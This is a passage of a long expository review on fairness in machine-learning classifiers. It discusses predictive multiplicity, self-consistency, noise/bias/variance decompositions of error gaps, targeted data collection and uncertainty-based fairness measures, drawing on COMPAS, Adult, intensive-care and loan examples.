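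Scarce data can also cause errors that retraining doesn't reveal. Developers usually train one model for everybody and choose the weights that minimise the total error. If a group makes up 2% of the cases, mistakes about it barely affect that total, and the model may apply the majority's pattern to everyone. For example, a long time in one job might predict loan repayment in the majority, while many people in the minority who reliably repay do seasonal work. Every retrained model will then underestimate how likely they are to repay, because the majority makes up most of every sample.

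This limits how useful epistemic uncertainty is as the warning Bhatt and colleagues propose. They count doubt about which type of model to use as epistemic, but an ensemble of models of one type doesn't measure it. The seasonal workers would get wrong predictions with low measured uncertainty. Comparing error rates between groups would reveal the problem, but, as Bhatt and colleagues note, the available samples are often too small to show whether a bias exists.

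### Rare or untypical?

A group with many records can also lack useful data. Police hold many records about heavily policed neighbourhoods, but those records partly reflect where officers patrolled. Similarly, if a model was trained on thousands of young women who all had symptoms, a hospital may learn little from it about young women who come for routine screening.

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Their training data underrepresented people who did not reoffend. A former prisoner counts as not having reoffended only after five years, so for people released between 2015 and 2018 the data could include only those who had already returned to prison. As a result, about 55% of the people in the training data had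 reoffended, compared with 29% of those released in 2019, the group Singh and Castillo used to test their models.

When the sample of a group is unrepresentative, more records of the same kind make estimates more precise but no less biased. Correcting the bias takes different cases, whereas more of the same would be enough if the group were merely rare. The selective labels problem also leaves lenders with unrepresentative samples.

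### Equally good models that disagree

Suppose a bank has records of 100 past borrowers and considers two simple rules. One is to lend to people with a high income, and the other to people who have been in their job for a long time.

| | Borrowers | Repaid | Income rule | Job rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, long in job | 45 | 45 | Lend | Lend |
| High income, new in job | 6 | 3 | Lend | Refuse |
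| Low income, long in job | 4 | 2 | Refuse | Lend |
| Low income, new in job | 45 | 0 | Refuse | Refuse |

Each rule is wrong about five people, so both are 95% accurate. Carla has a high income and a new job. She gets the loan under the income rule but not under the job rule, and the records give the bank no reason to prefer either. Three of the six borrowers like her repaid, which is consistent with a true repayment rate from about 12% to 88%. If most people like Carla have recently moved to the country, the bank's choice of rule will mainly affect immigrants.

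Predictive multiplicity occurs when several equally accurate models give the same person different predictions. Researchers call the collection of near-best models the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Developers produce different models by choosing different features or settings, but *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) points out that noise in the data and randomness in training can lead to different models even when these choices are fixed.

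*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on multiplicity and compares it with predictive uncertainty. Measures of uncertainty cover all models that are plausible given the data, including some that nobody would use, whereas multiplicity covers only models good enough to be chosen. Multiplicity therefore shows how much a person's result depends on which model the developer chooses. Ganesh and colleagues also say that comparing alternative models adds little when the uncertainty comes from noise.

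The income and job rules disagree on 10 of the 100 borrowers, the most possible for two models with a 5% error rate, because they never make a mistake about the same person. Real models usually share some mistakes. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each one is wrong.

### Should fairness methods correct only some errors?

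*Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) argues that fairness methods should equalize error rates across groups only for errors caused by epistemic uncertainty. It uses disagreement between models to identify those errors.

Ali and colleagues assume that the type of model is flexible enough to capture the real pattern in the data. Under that assumption, if all near-best models make the same wrong prediction about a person, the mistake must come from noise. If the models disagree, the data do not determine which one is right. The cases on which they disagree, called the ambiguous region, should therefore contain all the epistemic errors, along with some caused by noise.

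A conventional fairness method may have to change decisions about clear cases in order to equalise all errors between groups. Ali and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that are both 80% accurate but disagree about 29% of cases. The first classifier's false positive rate is 32 percentage points higher for one group, while the second's is 25 points higher for the other group. Equalising the rates with a conventional method lowers accuracy to 68% and gives a negative result to many people who clearly should have received a positive one.

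To find the ambiguous region, Ali and colleagues search for models that contradict the most accurate one while losing at most one or two percentage points of accuracy. In the more thorough version, they take each training case in turn, force a new model to reverse the decision on it, and keep the model if it is still accurate enough. They then draw one of the models at random for each decision, with probabilities $w_\theta$ that make the expected gap as small as possible:

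$$\min_{w}\;\Bigl|\sum_{\theta} w_\theta\,\bigl(\text{Err}_1(\theta)-\text{Err}_0(\theta)\bigr)\Bigr|,\qquad w_\theta\ge 0,\quad \sum_\theta w_\theta=1,$$

where $\text{Err}_1(\theta)$ and $\text{Err}_0(\theta)$ are the two groups' error rates in the ambiguous region under model $\theta$. With gaps of 32 and −25 points, for example, using the first model 44% of the time and the second 56% of the time gives an expected gap of zero.

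On COMPAS, the thorough search placed half of the defendants in the ambiguous region. The table shows how many percentage points higher the false positive rate was for Black defendants than for white defendants. Negative values mean the rate was higher for white defendants.

| Method | Everyone | Models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model | 19 | 24 | 11 |
| Conventional fairness method | −2 | 24 | −34 |
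| Random choice of model | 14 | 24 | 1 |

All three were about 66% accurate. The conventional method nearly closed the overall gap, but only by offsetting a large gap against Black defendants in the clear cases with a larger one against white defendants in the ambiguous cases. Choosing a model at random removed the gap in the ambiguous cases but left most of the overall gap. On records of police stops in New York, it reduced the gap in the ambiguous cases only from 25 to 18 points, and accuracy fell from 75% to 73%.

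Whether to leave the remaining 24 points alone depends on whether those errors are noise. When Ali and colleagues randomly reversed up to 20% of the labels in an artificial dataset, their method still found the same sparse clusters of cases. But models also agree when labels are wrong in one direction, as with unrecorded illness or unequal arrests. The main experiments used linear models, with only seven features for COMPAS, so the models may have agreed because they were all too simple. The size of the ambiguous region is also uncertain, since a quicker search on COMPAS found 12% instead of 50%.

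### Would the decision survive retraining?

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how far a person's prediction depends on the training sample. They drew 101 random samples from the same training data, trained a model on each, and compared the models' predictions for people outside the training data. If $B_0$ of $B$ models predict "no" for someone and $B_1$ predict "yes", the self-consistency of her prediction is

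$$\text{SC}=1-\frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

Self-consistency is the chance that two of the 101 models, picked at random, agree about a person. It is 1 if all 101 agree, 0.80 if they split 90 to 11, and about 0.5 if they split 51 to 50. In the last case, the person's prediction is effectively a coin toss. The measure doesn't use the person's actual outcome, so a prediction can be perfectly self-consistent and still be wrong.

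With random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on COMPAS, self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half of the people, which means that the predictions of at least 19 of the 101 models differed from the majority prediction. For nearly a quarter of the people it was close to 0.5, but it was almost the same across racial groups. On Adult, predictions were more consistent overall but clearly less consistent for men than for women. The 50,000-dollar cut-off may explain this, since few women in the dataset were above it and models could easily make the same prediction for the rest. A group's predictions can therefore be stable because most of its members have the same outcome, even if the models have learned little about them.

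Cooper and colleagues then combined the 101 models by majority vote and withheld a prediction when self-consistency was below 0.75, meaning that more than 14 models disagreed with the majority. On the Adult dataset, the error rate was 8% for the predictions they kept, compared with 17% for a typical single model. The error rate for the withheld predictions would have been close to 40%.

Cooper and colleagues' most surprising result was that, in almost every task they tried, the groups' error rates were nearly equal once they accounted for unstable predictions, even without any fairness method. On COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates was between 1.8 and 3 percentage points. Single models often had large gaps, but these varied so much between models that they mostly cancelled out on average. They concluded that many published findings of unfairness may reflect which few models the researchers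 happened to train.

There were exceptions. On the Adult dataset, the gap in false negative rates between men and women shrank only from 6.3 to 4.1 points. In New York mortgage data, one version of the method made predictions more stable, which reduced the false negative rate from 10.1% to 8.0% for Hispanic applicants and from 9.4% to 5.8% for other applicants, who were the majority. The gap therefore grew from 0.7 to 2.2 points.

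The COMPAS result also conflicts with that of Ali and colleagues, whose most accurate model had a gap of 19 points on the same source data. Unstable training is unlikely to explain the difference, because their figure is an average over five runs. The choice of groups may matter, since Ali and colleagues compared Black defendants with white defendants, while Cooper and colleagues compared white defendants with everyone else. Other choices in preparing the data may matter too. Near-equality on this dataset thus depends on more than stable predictions. A court or bank also typically uses only one model, so if that model has a large gap, the people it misclassifies aren't helped by other models that would have erred in the opposite direction.

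### Fairness methods can make decisions less stable

*Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a fairness requirement can make decisions more arbitrary, even though it rules out some of the competing models. In the paper's simplest example, a classifier uses a single score, and one threshold is clearly the most accurate. That threshold has an average gap in error rates of 0.15 between groups, but a rule then limits the gap to 0.10. Two other thresholds, one higher and one lower, satisfy the rule and are as accurate as each other. Anyone whose score lies between them will be accepted or refused depending on which one the developer picks.

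Long and colleagues tested this on data about American high-school students. They trained ten models that differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the random steps in training. At first, the models mostly gave each student the same prediction. After they applied a fairness method to each model, predictions were still consistent for about half of the students, but for 20% they were comparable to a coin flip. The usual checks did not detect this, because the models remained similar in accuracy and fairness.

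The results were similar for Brazilian college entrance exams. The methods reduced the average gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Two of the methods made scores more stable for half of the students and much less stable for the other half. A third produced models whose predictions agreed for 90% of students, so the loss of stability depends on the method.

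Even accurate models that satisfy group fairness can be arbitrary in this way. Long and colleagues proved that if $m$ models each have an error rate of $\epsilon$, the share of people who get conflicting predictions can be as high as $m\epsilon$, up to 100%, even if every model is equally accurate for all groups. With an error rate of 5%, 20 models could give conflicting predictions about everyone.

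Long and colleagues propose averaging the models' scores. With 30 models in each average, the Brazilian predictions became as stable as they had been before the fairness method was applied. For the American data, 17 models were enough. The averaged models also remained fair in these tests, though Long and colleagues could not prove that this always happens.

### How common is it, and whom does it affect?

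Later studies found different amounts of variation between the predictions of good models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that models with similar accuracy gave conflicting predictions for up to about 50% of cases. In Catalonia, Singh and Castillo compared 78 models and found that two chosen at random gave the same prediction for a person 91% of the time.

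Part of this difference comes from how disagreement was measured. The 50% figure counts every case on which at least one model differed from the others, and by that standard about 30% of the Catalan cases were disputed. Still, the Catalan models agreed more than the rule of thumb about error rates would suggest. Comparable models in the study were wrong about 35% of the time, but pairs of models disagreed on only 9% of people, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. Most of the disputed cases were close to the threshold.

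Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements helped increase agreement. They searched for models with small error gaps and excluded any in which progress in rehabilitation raised a prisoner's risk score. Long and colleagues found less agreement after adding fairness requirements, so such requirements can evidently either increase or reduce it.

The evidence is also mixed on whether small groups receive the most arbitrary predictions. Ganesh and colleagues expect underrepresented groups to face more arbitrariness because models have less information about them. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work in which predictions varied more for people from minority groups. In *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024), low self-consistency was twice as common for Asian people as for any other racial group in a collection of face photographs.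 When the same study tested models that detect abusive comments, 68% of the comments that mentioned Muslims could be classified either way depending on the model. But Cooper and colleagues found no racial difference on COMPAS, and Singh and Castillo found high agreement within each subgroup as well as overall.

Small groups are also the hardest to check. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care across 158 groups of patients. An index combining the death rate and the models' disagreement was highest for heart patients aged 80 or over, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. Only the broader group of all heart patients had enough data. One model was also clearly less accurate overall, which may explain some of the disagreement.

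### Is an arbitrary decision unfair in itself?

Carla might complain that the bank refused her for no good reason, since an equally accurate rule would have approved her loan. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* cites the term "crisis of justifiability" for this problem. People tend to see such arbitrary decisions as unfair, according to research cited in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026).

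Some philosophers reply that an arbitrary refusal does not by itself wrong anyone. In their view, a lender's decision is arbitrary if it serves the lender's own aims badly. A lender that uses a poor rule loses money, but it does not owe it to applicants to pursue profit efficiently. Chance does not make a decision unfair either, since people often regard lotteries as a model of fairness. A lender does wrong an applicant if it breaks a promise to her or refuses her because of her race, but the wrong is then the broken promise or the discrimination, not the arbitrariness.

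On this view, arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when it is repeated on a large scale. If ten banks each choose their own model, and each model has an even chance of accepting Carla, the chance that all ten refuse her is about 0.1%. If all ten use the same model, the chance is 50%. One developer's choice could then shut her out of borrowing altogether, and checking that error rates are equal across groups would not reveal this. Separate models may not help much if developers train them all on the same few public datasets.

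This creates a conflict between two remedies. Averaging many models, as Long and colleagues do, gives Carla the same answer every time. But if every bank adopts the same average, they will all misjudge the same people. Drawing a model at random for each decision, as Ali and colleagues do, gives her a new chance at each bank. However, two identical applicants can then get different answers from the same bank, and Singh and Castillo cite evidence that people dislike decisions made this way.

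The better remedy depends on whether people have alternatives. Ganesh and colleagues accept some arbitrariness in hiring, because people usually apply to several employers, but find it much more troubling in law and medicine, where a person often gets a single decision. Spreading errors across many decision-makers can't help a prisoner who faces only one parole board. For prisoners, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk score from any of the good models, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. In their test, this policy had a false positive rate of 28%, compared with 43% for a typical single model. However, the false negative rate rose from 17% to 31%, so the policy missed more people who went on to reoffend.

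Arbitrary decisions are more objectionable when they fall mainly on one group. Discrimination law sometimes allows a rule that harms a protected group if the rule serves a business need. If most people like Carla are immigrants, a bank can't easily argue that it needs the job rule, because the income rule would have been just as accurate.

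## How can one find the cause of an error gap and reduce it?

Noisy records and scarce data can cause error gaps of the same size, so the size of a gap does not show how to reduce it. A bank might need records of more past borrowers from one group, new information about each applicant, or a different type of model. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) developed a way to find out which of these would help. They recommend doing this before forcing a model to meet a group fairness criterion, because such constraints can reduce accuracy, which in a hospital means more mistakes about patients.

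### Noise, bias and variance

Take everyone with the same features $x$, such as applicants with identical credit files. Suppose the bank could train its model many times, each time on a new random sample of past borrowers. Chen and colleagues define three quantities for these people:

- Noise, $N(x)$, is how often the best possible prediction is wrong. If 80% of these people repay, the best prediction is "will repay" and the noise is 0.2.
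- Bias, $B(x)$, is 0 if most of the models give the best prediction and 1 if most of them give the other one.
- Variance, $V(x)$, is the share of models that disagree with the majority of models.

Bias here has a narrow statistical meaning, separate from prejudice and measurement bias. Noise corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. Variance is the disagreement between retrained models, which self-consistency also measures.

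If $q$ is the share of models that give the best prediction, the expected error rate for these people is

$$\text{error}(x)=(2q-1)\,N(x)+B(x)\pm V(x).$$

The sign before $V$ is plus when most models give the best prediction and minus when most give the other one, because in that case the models that disagree with the majority are better. For squared error, the usual measure when a model predicts a number, the three terms add up without weights or sign changes.

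Chen and colleagues proved that a group's expected error is the sum of the averages of these terms over its members. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is therefore made up of three differences:

$$\text{gap}=\bigl|(\bar N_0-\bar N_1)+(\bar B_0-\bar B_1)+(\bar V_0-\bar V_1)\bigr|.$$

The same split works for false positive and false negative rates.

Suppose a bank's model predicts whether people will repay their loans, and every mistake counts the same. "Will repay" is the best prediction for everyone, but most versions of the model predict that seasonal workers won't repay, and all the seasonal workers are in group B.

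| | Noise | Models that predict "will repay" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 95% | 14% |
| Group B, regular workers (90% of the group) | 20% | 90% | 26% |
| Group B, seasonal workers (10% of the group) | 20% | 10% | 74% |

For seasonal workers, the formula gives −0.8 × 0.2 + 1 − 0.1 = 0.74. Averaging over each group splits the gap as follows, in percentage points:

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
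|---|---|---|---|
| Noise term | 9.0 | 12.8 | 3.8 |
| Bias term | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Variance term | 5.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Error rate | 14.0 | 30.8 | 16.8 |

### Matching the remedy to the cause

A difference in bias means that the type of model is not flexible enough to fit both groups, so the remedy is a more flexible one. More training cases reduce variance, and new variables reduce noise. The bank in the example could apply all three in turn:

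| | Error in A | Error in B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 14% | 30.8% | 16.8 |
| A flexible model treats seasonal workers like regular ones | 14% | 26% | 12 |
| More data makes all versions of the model agree | 10% | 20% | 10 |
| A new variable halves the noise in group B | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The order of these steps matters. If the bank bought more data first and kept its old type of model, the different versions of the model would all come to predict that seasonal workers default. The error rate for these workers would rise from 74% to 80%, and the gap would shrink only to 16 points.

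The example also shows that the split does not predict what each remedy will achieve. The noise term contributed 3.8 points at the start but accounts for all 10 points that remain after the second remedy, because the weight on noise, $2q-1$, depends on the model. Chen and colleagues say that noise cancels out when comparing two models on the same data, which is exactly true for squared error but not for error rates.

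Once every version of the model gives the best prediction for everyone, no model with the same features can lower group B's error rate below 20%. The bank could then close the gap only by making more mistakes about group A, for instance by reversing one in eight of group A's predictions at random. Chen and colleagues proved more generally that if noise differs between groups, no model can have a gap of zero unless it uses new information or has more bias or variance than the best possible model.

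Some fairness methods randomise predictions in this way. Chen and colleagues consider this ethically unjustifiable when a model scores how ill patients are. They accept trading accuracy for fairness only if the model is already close to the best possible one and nobody can measure more variables.

### Estimating what more data would achieve

Before paying for more data, a developer can estimate its effect from the data at hand. She trains the model on subsets of different sizes, measures each group's error on cases she held back, and fits a learning curve to the results:

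$$\text{error}(n)=a\,n^{-b}+c,$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases, $a$ and $b$ describe how much error more data can remove and how quickly, and $c$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. This floor consists of noise and any bias that the type of model can't lose.

In the invented example below, group A's curve is $n^{-0.5}+0.10$. Group B's is either $2n^{-0.5}+0.10$, with the same floor as A, or $n^{-0.5}+0.20$, with a higher floor.

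| Training cases per group | Group A | Group B, same floor | Group B, higher floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 400 | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 12% | 21% |

With 100 cases, the gap is 10 points under both possibilities. By 400 cases the gap differs between them, and at 10,000 it has almost closed in one and not changed in the other. But Chen and colleagues show that two real curves can cross twice, so a gap may close and then open again as the data grow.

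### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues first tried the method on 32,561 records from the Adult dataset. A random forest missed 38.8% of the men and 44.8% of the women who earned more than $50,000. The margins of error overlap, so the size of this gap in false negative rates is uncertain. It is clearer that the gap narrows with more training data, since it fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 cases.

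The fitted curves suggest that adding data beyond that point would help little. With unlimited data, the false negative gap would still be about 4 points, and the false positive gap would stay at about 8. Cooper and colleagues still found a similar false negative gap on the Adult dataset after dealing with unstable predictions.

Chen and colleagues looked for types of people for whom the gap was unusually large, to find out which new variables might help. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, the figures were 54% and 46%. The researchers suggest that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might reduce the gap.

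The second test used clinical notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston to predict who would die in hospital. Error rates differed between the five ethnic groups, but the smallest groups did not always have the highest error. Hispanic patients had the lowest, although they made up only about 3% of the total, compared with 71% for white patients. Black and Hispanic patients had very different error rates although almost the same share of each group died, so base rates don't explain the differences either.

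Chen and colleagues then sorted the notes by topic. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 0.12 for Hispanic patients to 0.30 for those whose ethnicity the hospital recorded as "other". The dataset has only 832 Hispanic patients, so the 0.12 rate comes from few cancer cases. The learning curves suggested that data from more patients would not reduce the errors for every group, so Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead.

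In the third test, a model predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews. The mean squared error was 0.224 for reviews of books by men and 0.358 for reviews of books by women, which made up only 18% of the total. The fitted floors were almost identical, at 0.0011 and 0.0013, which suggests that the gap came from a lack of data rather than noise. Chen and colleagues concluded that collecting more reviews of women's books might close the gap completely.

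This conclusion needs some caution, because a floor near zero would mean that a review's text reveals its rating almost perfectly, which is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues also simulated targeted collection with existing reviews. They limited the reviews of men's books to 1,939 and added reviews of women's books until the numbers were equal. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's, which reversed the gap. Part of the improvement may have come from removing reviews of men's books rather than adding reviews of women's.

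### Noise is the hardest part to measure

A developer can easily estimate variance by retraining her model on random samples, as Cooper and colleagues did. To measure noise directly, she would need many people with identical features and different outcomes. Such people are rare in Chen and colleagues' version of Adult, which has 105 features. Some statistical methods fill in the missing comparisons by making assumptions, but their results on Adult conflicted. One method estimated the noise for men at no more than 4%, and another at no less than 10%. The only consistent result was that noise was higher for men than for women, probably because so few women were above the income cut-off.

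Chen and colleagues created artificial data with known noise and found it difficult to recover the error floor, the level at which error stops falling as data is added, by extending learning curves. Even an accurate floor would not show how much of it is noise and how much is bias. A developer can still use the curves to judge with some confidence whether more of the same data will help. If it won't, she has to test whether a more flexible model lowers the floor. If several quite different types of model level off at the same error, that suggests noise but doesn't prove it.

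The method also takes the recorded outcomes as correct, so it can't reveal measurement bias in the labels.

"Bias" and "variance" sometimes have different meanings in newer tools. *FairTree* (2026), a method for auditing models, sorts differences between groups into bias and variance, but its variance is the spread of prediction errors within a group, which noise also increases. A developer who applied Chen and colleagues' remedy for variance to a FairTree result might therefore collect thousands of new cases without reducing the gap.

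### Does collecting more data work in practice?

In a survey for *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), 73% of respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem said they had collected more training data to address it. Later evidence on whether this helps is mixed.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, extended the learning curve to allow for what a model learns about one group from the others:

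$$\text{error}_g=\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q}+\delta_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of cases from group $g$ and $n$ is the number from all groups. If $\tau_g$ is large compared with $\sigma_g$, data about anyone will help the group almost as much as data about its own members.

When the groups differ only in size, the model implies that small groups should make up a larger share of the training data than of the population, even if the only aim is the best average accuracy. This is because an extra case adds more information about a group with few cases than about one with many. If $p=1$, for instance, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the data. In experiments, Rolf and colleagues found that giving more weight to the existing cases from a small group could help, but that the make-up of the dataset affected accuracy more consistently. They also showed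 that a small first sample can guide how many cases to collect from each group.

*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) objects that targeted collection makes the sample unrepresentative of the population. It also criticises researchers for assuming that any difference in outcomes between groups must come from inaccurate data. This second objection matters more when the aim is equal decisions, as in demographic parity, than when the aim is to reduce errors about a group the model has little information about.

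Some of the best evidence that collecting more data helps comes from work on images. Ding and colleagues cite IBM's report that training on a more diverse set of photographs cut its face-analysis errors for darker-skinned women to a tenth of their earlier level. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that equal numbers of images per group did not remove the error gaps in two photograph collections, but extra images of the groups with the most errors reduced the gaps. A group may therefore need more than an equal share of the training data.

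Ding and colleagues found no such benefit in census data. They compared a model trained on about 50,000 people from 1994 with one trained on 1.6 million people from 2018. The gap between the shares of white and Black high earners that the model correctly identified grew from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. The survey, the year and the real value of the 50,000-dollar threshold for high earners also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size. Ding and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for why the result differs from that for images. A clear photograph usually shows what the model has to identify, so there is little noise and more data can push errors towards zero for everyone. The information on a census form does not fully determine a person's income, so many errors will remain however large the dataset is.

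In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the total amount of training data fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. They did this for many ways of grouping chest X-rays, photographs of skin and online comments. For some groups, the share made no difference. A chest X-ray model was as accurate for old patients when its final training included none of them as when it included only them. But a skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any images from that source.

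The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. Groups that had been rare in the earlier data, or for which the model had performed badly, often gained nothing. Alloula and colleagues found that a better predictor was how far the model separates the groups in its internal representation, the list of numbers into which it converts each image or text. What the model learns from one group carries over to another that it represents similarly, but a group it represents separately needs its own cases. A developer can measure this separation before collecting more data. Alloula and colleagues also tried fitting power-law curves to their results, but small changes in the data altered the curves considerably, so Chen and colleagues' method may be unreliable for planning data purchases.

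*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), which shares an author with the 2018 work, challenges that work's advice most directly. The study used data from 12 American hospitals, starting with 1,000 intensive-care patients from one hospital and adding up to 1,000 from the same hospital or another. At one hospital, adding data from any source made predictions more accurate overall and for white and Black patients, but almost always less accurate for patients of other ethnicities. At another, accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell considerably. Adding data from the same hospital could also lower a group's accuracy.

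Tan and colleagues then tested several rules for choosing which data to add. They chose data in which a group made up a larger share, data with more members of the group, or data whose members of the group resembled the hospital's own patients. None of these rules reliably improved the model's accuracy for that group. They tested each model on only 400 patients, so some of the declines in small groups may be due to chance. Still, a hospital that relied on any of these rules could easily have made its model worse for the patients it wanted to help.

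Accuracy was more closely related to whether the model predicted the outcome about as often as it occurred in the group. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts death for 20% of a group when 10% die must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. The finding is still useful because recalibration can correct such a mismatch. Tan and colleagues got the best results by combining added data with recalibration.

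Collecting data can also harm the people it describes. Rolf and colleagues note that it can burden a group with surveillance or bypass its members' consent. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) warns that pursuing fairness can itself become a reason to expand surveillance, and recommends giving communities a say in how organisations collect and use data about them.

### How close is a model to the best possible trade-off?

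A developer who can't get better data may want to know how much fairness she can achieve with what she has. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calculates the highest accuracy that any model could reach while keeping the difference between groups below a chosen limit, assuming unlimited training data and computing power. Plotting this accuracy for every limit gives a curve called the fairness Pareto frontier.

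Suppose two groups are equally large and noise is 10% in one and 20% in the other. The best possible accuracy is 85% if the error rates may differ and 80% if they must be equal. A model with equal error rates and 74% accuracy is 6 points below the frontier. Wang and colleagues call this shortfall epistemic discrimination, because a better model or fairness method could remove it. They use the frontier to measure aleatoric discrimination, the part that comes from the data. Chen and colleagues explain the gap of one model, whereas the frontier shows all the trade-offs that the data allow.

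Wang and colleagues compared five existing fairness methods with their estimate of the frontier. The best came close to the frontier on Adult, COMPAS, a German credit dataset and a survey of American high-school students. Wang and colleagues conclude that new fairness methods could add little on such datasets.

They then randomly erased 10%, 50% or 70% of the entries for women in Adult and 10% of those for men, and did the same for Black and white defendants in COMPAS. They filled each blank with the most common value for that feature. As the share of missing entries grew, the frontier fell, and a leading fairness method could equalise error rates only by losing much more accuracy. A developer in this position would gain more from completing the records than from trying another fairness method.

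Wang and colleagues trained and tested on the same data to imitate unlimited data, so their experiments don't show how well the methods work when a group has few cases. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) gives a version of the frontier for limited data, in which each group's error includes a variance term that shrinks as the sample grows. The line between the two kinds of discrimination also depends on how the data was prepared. Filling blanks with the most common value is a developer's decision, and a better method might have raised the frontier, but the effect of that decision is counted as part of the data. Kuzucu and colleagues add that calculating the frontier requires simplifications that limit its practical use, and they instead compare the groups' uncertainty directly.

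### Using noise to guide training

In *Fairness through Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Tahir, Cheng and Liu (2023) use estimates of noise during training. They reason that a model can't become much more accurate on ambiguous cases, so pursuing fairness there should sacrifice little accuracy. Ali and colleagues recommend almost the opposite, which is to equalise only epistemic errors.

Tahir and colleagues first vary the mix of groups and outcomes in each batch of training data, so that the model can't simply learn which outcome is typical of a group. A Bayesian neural network then estimates the aleatoric uncertainty of every case. Finally, they train the classifier mainly for correct predictions on clear cases and mainly for equal average prediction error across groups on ambiguous ones.

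On Adult and the German credit data, the method offered a better trade-off than seven established methods in most comparisons. The results for photographs of celebrities were less consistent, as a comparison with two other methods shows:

| | Tahir and colleagues' method | FairBatch | FairMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (0.5 is chance) | 0.602 | 0.562 | 0.549 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.021 | 0.035 | 0.044 |
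| Average gap in true and false positive rates | 0.108 | 0.047 | 0.041 |

The method had the smallest gap in true positive rates, but its average gap was more than twice as large as its rivals'. Tahir and colleagues suggest that FairMixup did well on this measure because its predictions were close to random, and random predictions treat groups equally. Their own method was not far above chance either, and results varied considerably between runs.

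Tahir and colleagues also removed the most ambiguous cases from the Adult and German data. Accuracy rose and the gap between men and women shrank, which supports their idea that noise contributes to unfairness. But this training method can only shift the errors that noise causes from some people to others. It also depends on reliable estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. If these are too high for large groups, as de Jong and colleagues' results suggest they might be, the method will enforce fairness in the wrong cases.

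## Is a classifier unfair if it is less certain about one group?

So far, differences in uncertainty have mattered because they lead to unequal errors. Kuzucu and colleagues argue that these differences are also unfair in themselves. They define a model as fair if its average uncertainty is the same for every group. A model can fail this test even if it is wrong equally often about each group.

### Comparing average uncertainty

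To apply the definition, one estimates the uncertainty of every prediction, averages it within each group and divides the minority's average by the majority's:

$$F_u=\frac{U_u(\text{minority})}{U_u(\text{majority})},$$

where $u$ stands for aleatoric, epistemic or total uncertainty. Kuzucu and colleagues call a model unfair if the ratio is below 0.8 or above 1.2. Their aleatoric figures add up $p(1-p)$ for both classes, so they are twice as large as those in the loan example and can reach 0.5. The ratios are unaffected.

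Kuzucu and colleagues prove that equal uncertainty across groups does not guarantee equal error rates, or the reverse. One counterexample in each direction is enough to show this, so they trained Bayesian neural networks on small artificial datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy (minority, majority) | Aleatoric ratio | Epistemic ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95%, 95% | 4.68 | 1.01 |
| Second | 95%, 95% | 0.87 | 2.75 |
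| Third | 74%, 93% | 1.04 | 1.05 |

(The 275 in the paper's running text is a misprint for 2.75.) On the first two datasets, the two groups had nearly equal error rates but differed in one kind of uncertainty. On the third, their uncertainty was nearly equal, but the false positive rate was 38% for the minority and 4% for the majority.

The network was badly underconfident about the minority, so the ratio of 4.68 is probably not a sign of very noisy data about that group. The minority's average uncertainty was 0.49, which is what a network would get if it were about 56% sure of every prediction, but 95% of its predictions for the minority were right. The majority's average of 0.11 corresponds to being about 94% sure, which is close to the actual accuracy.

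Calibration limits how large the ratio can get. If a model is calibrated within a group and wrong about a share $e$ of its members, its average uncertainty on this scale must satisfy

$$e\;\le\;U\;\le\;2e(1-e).$$

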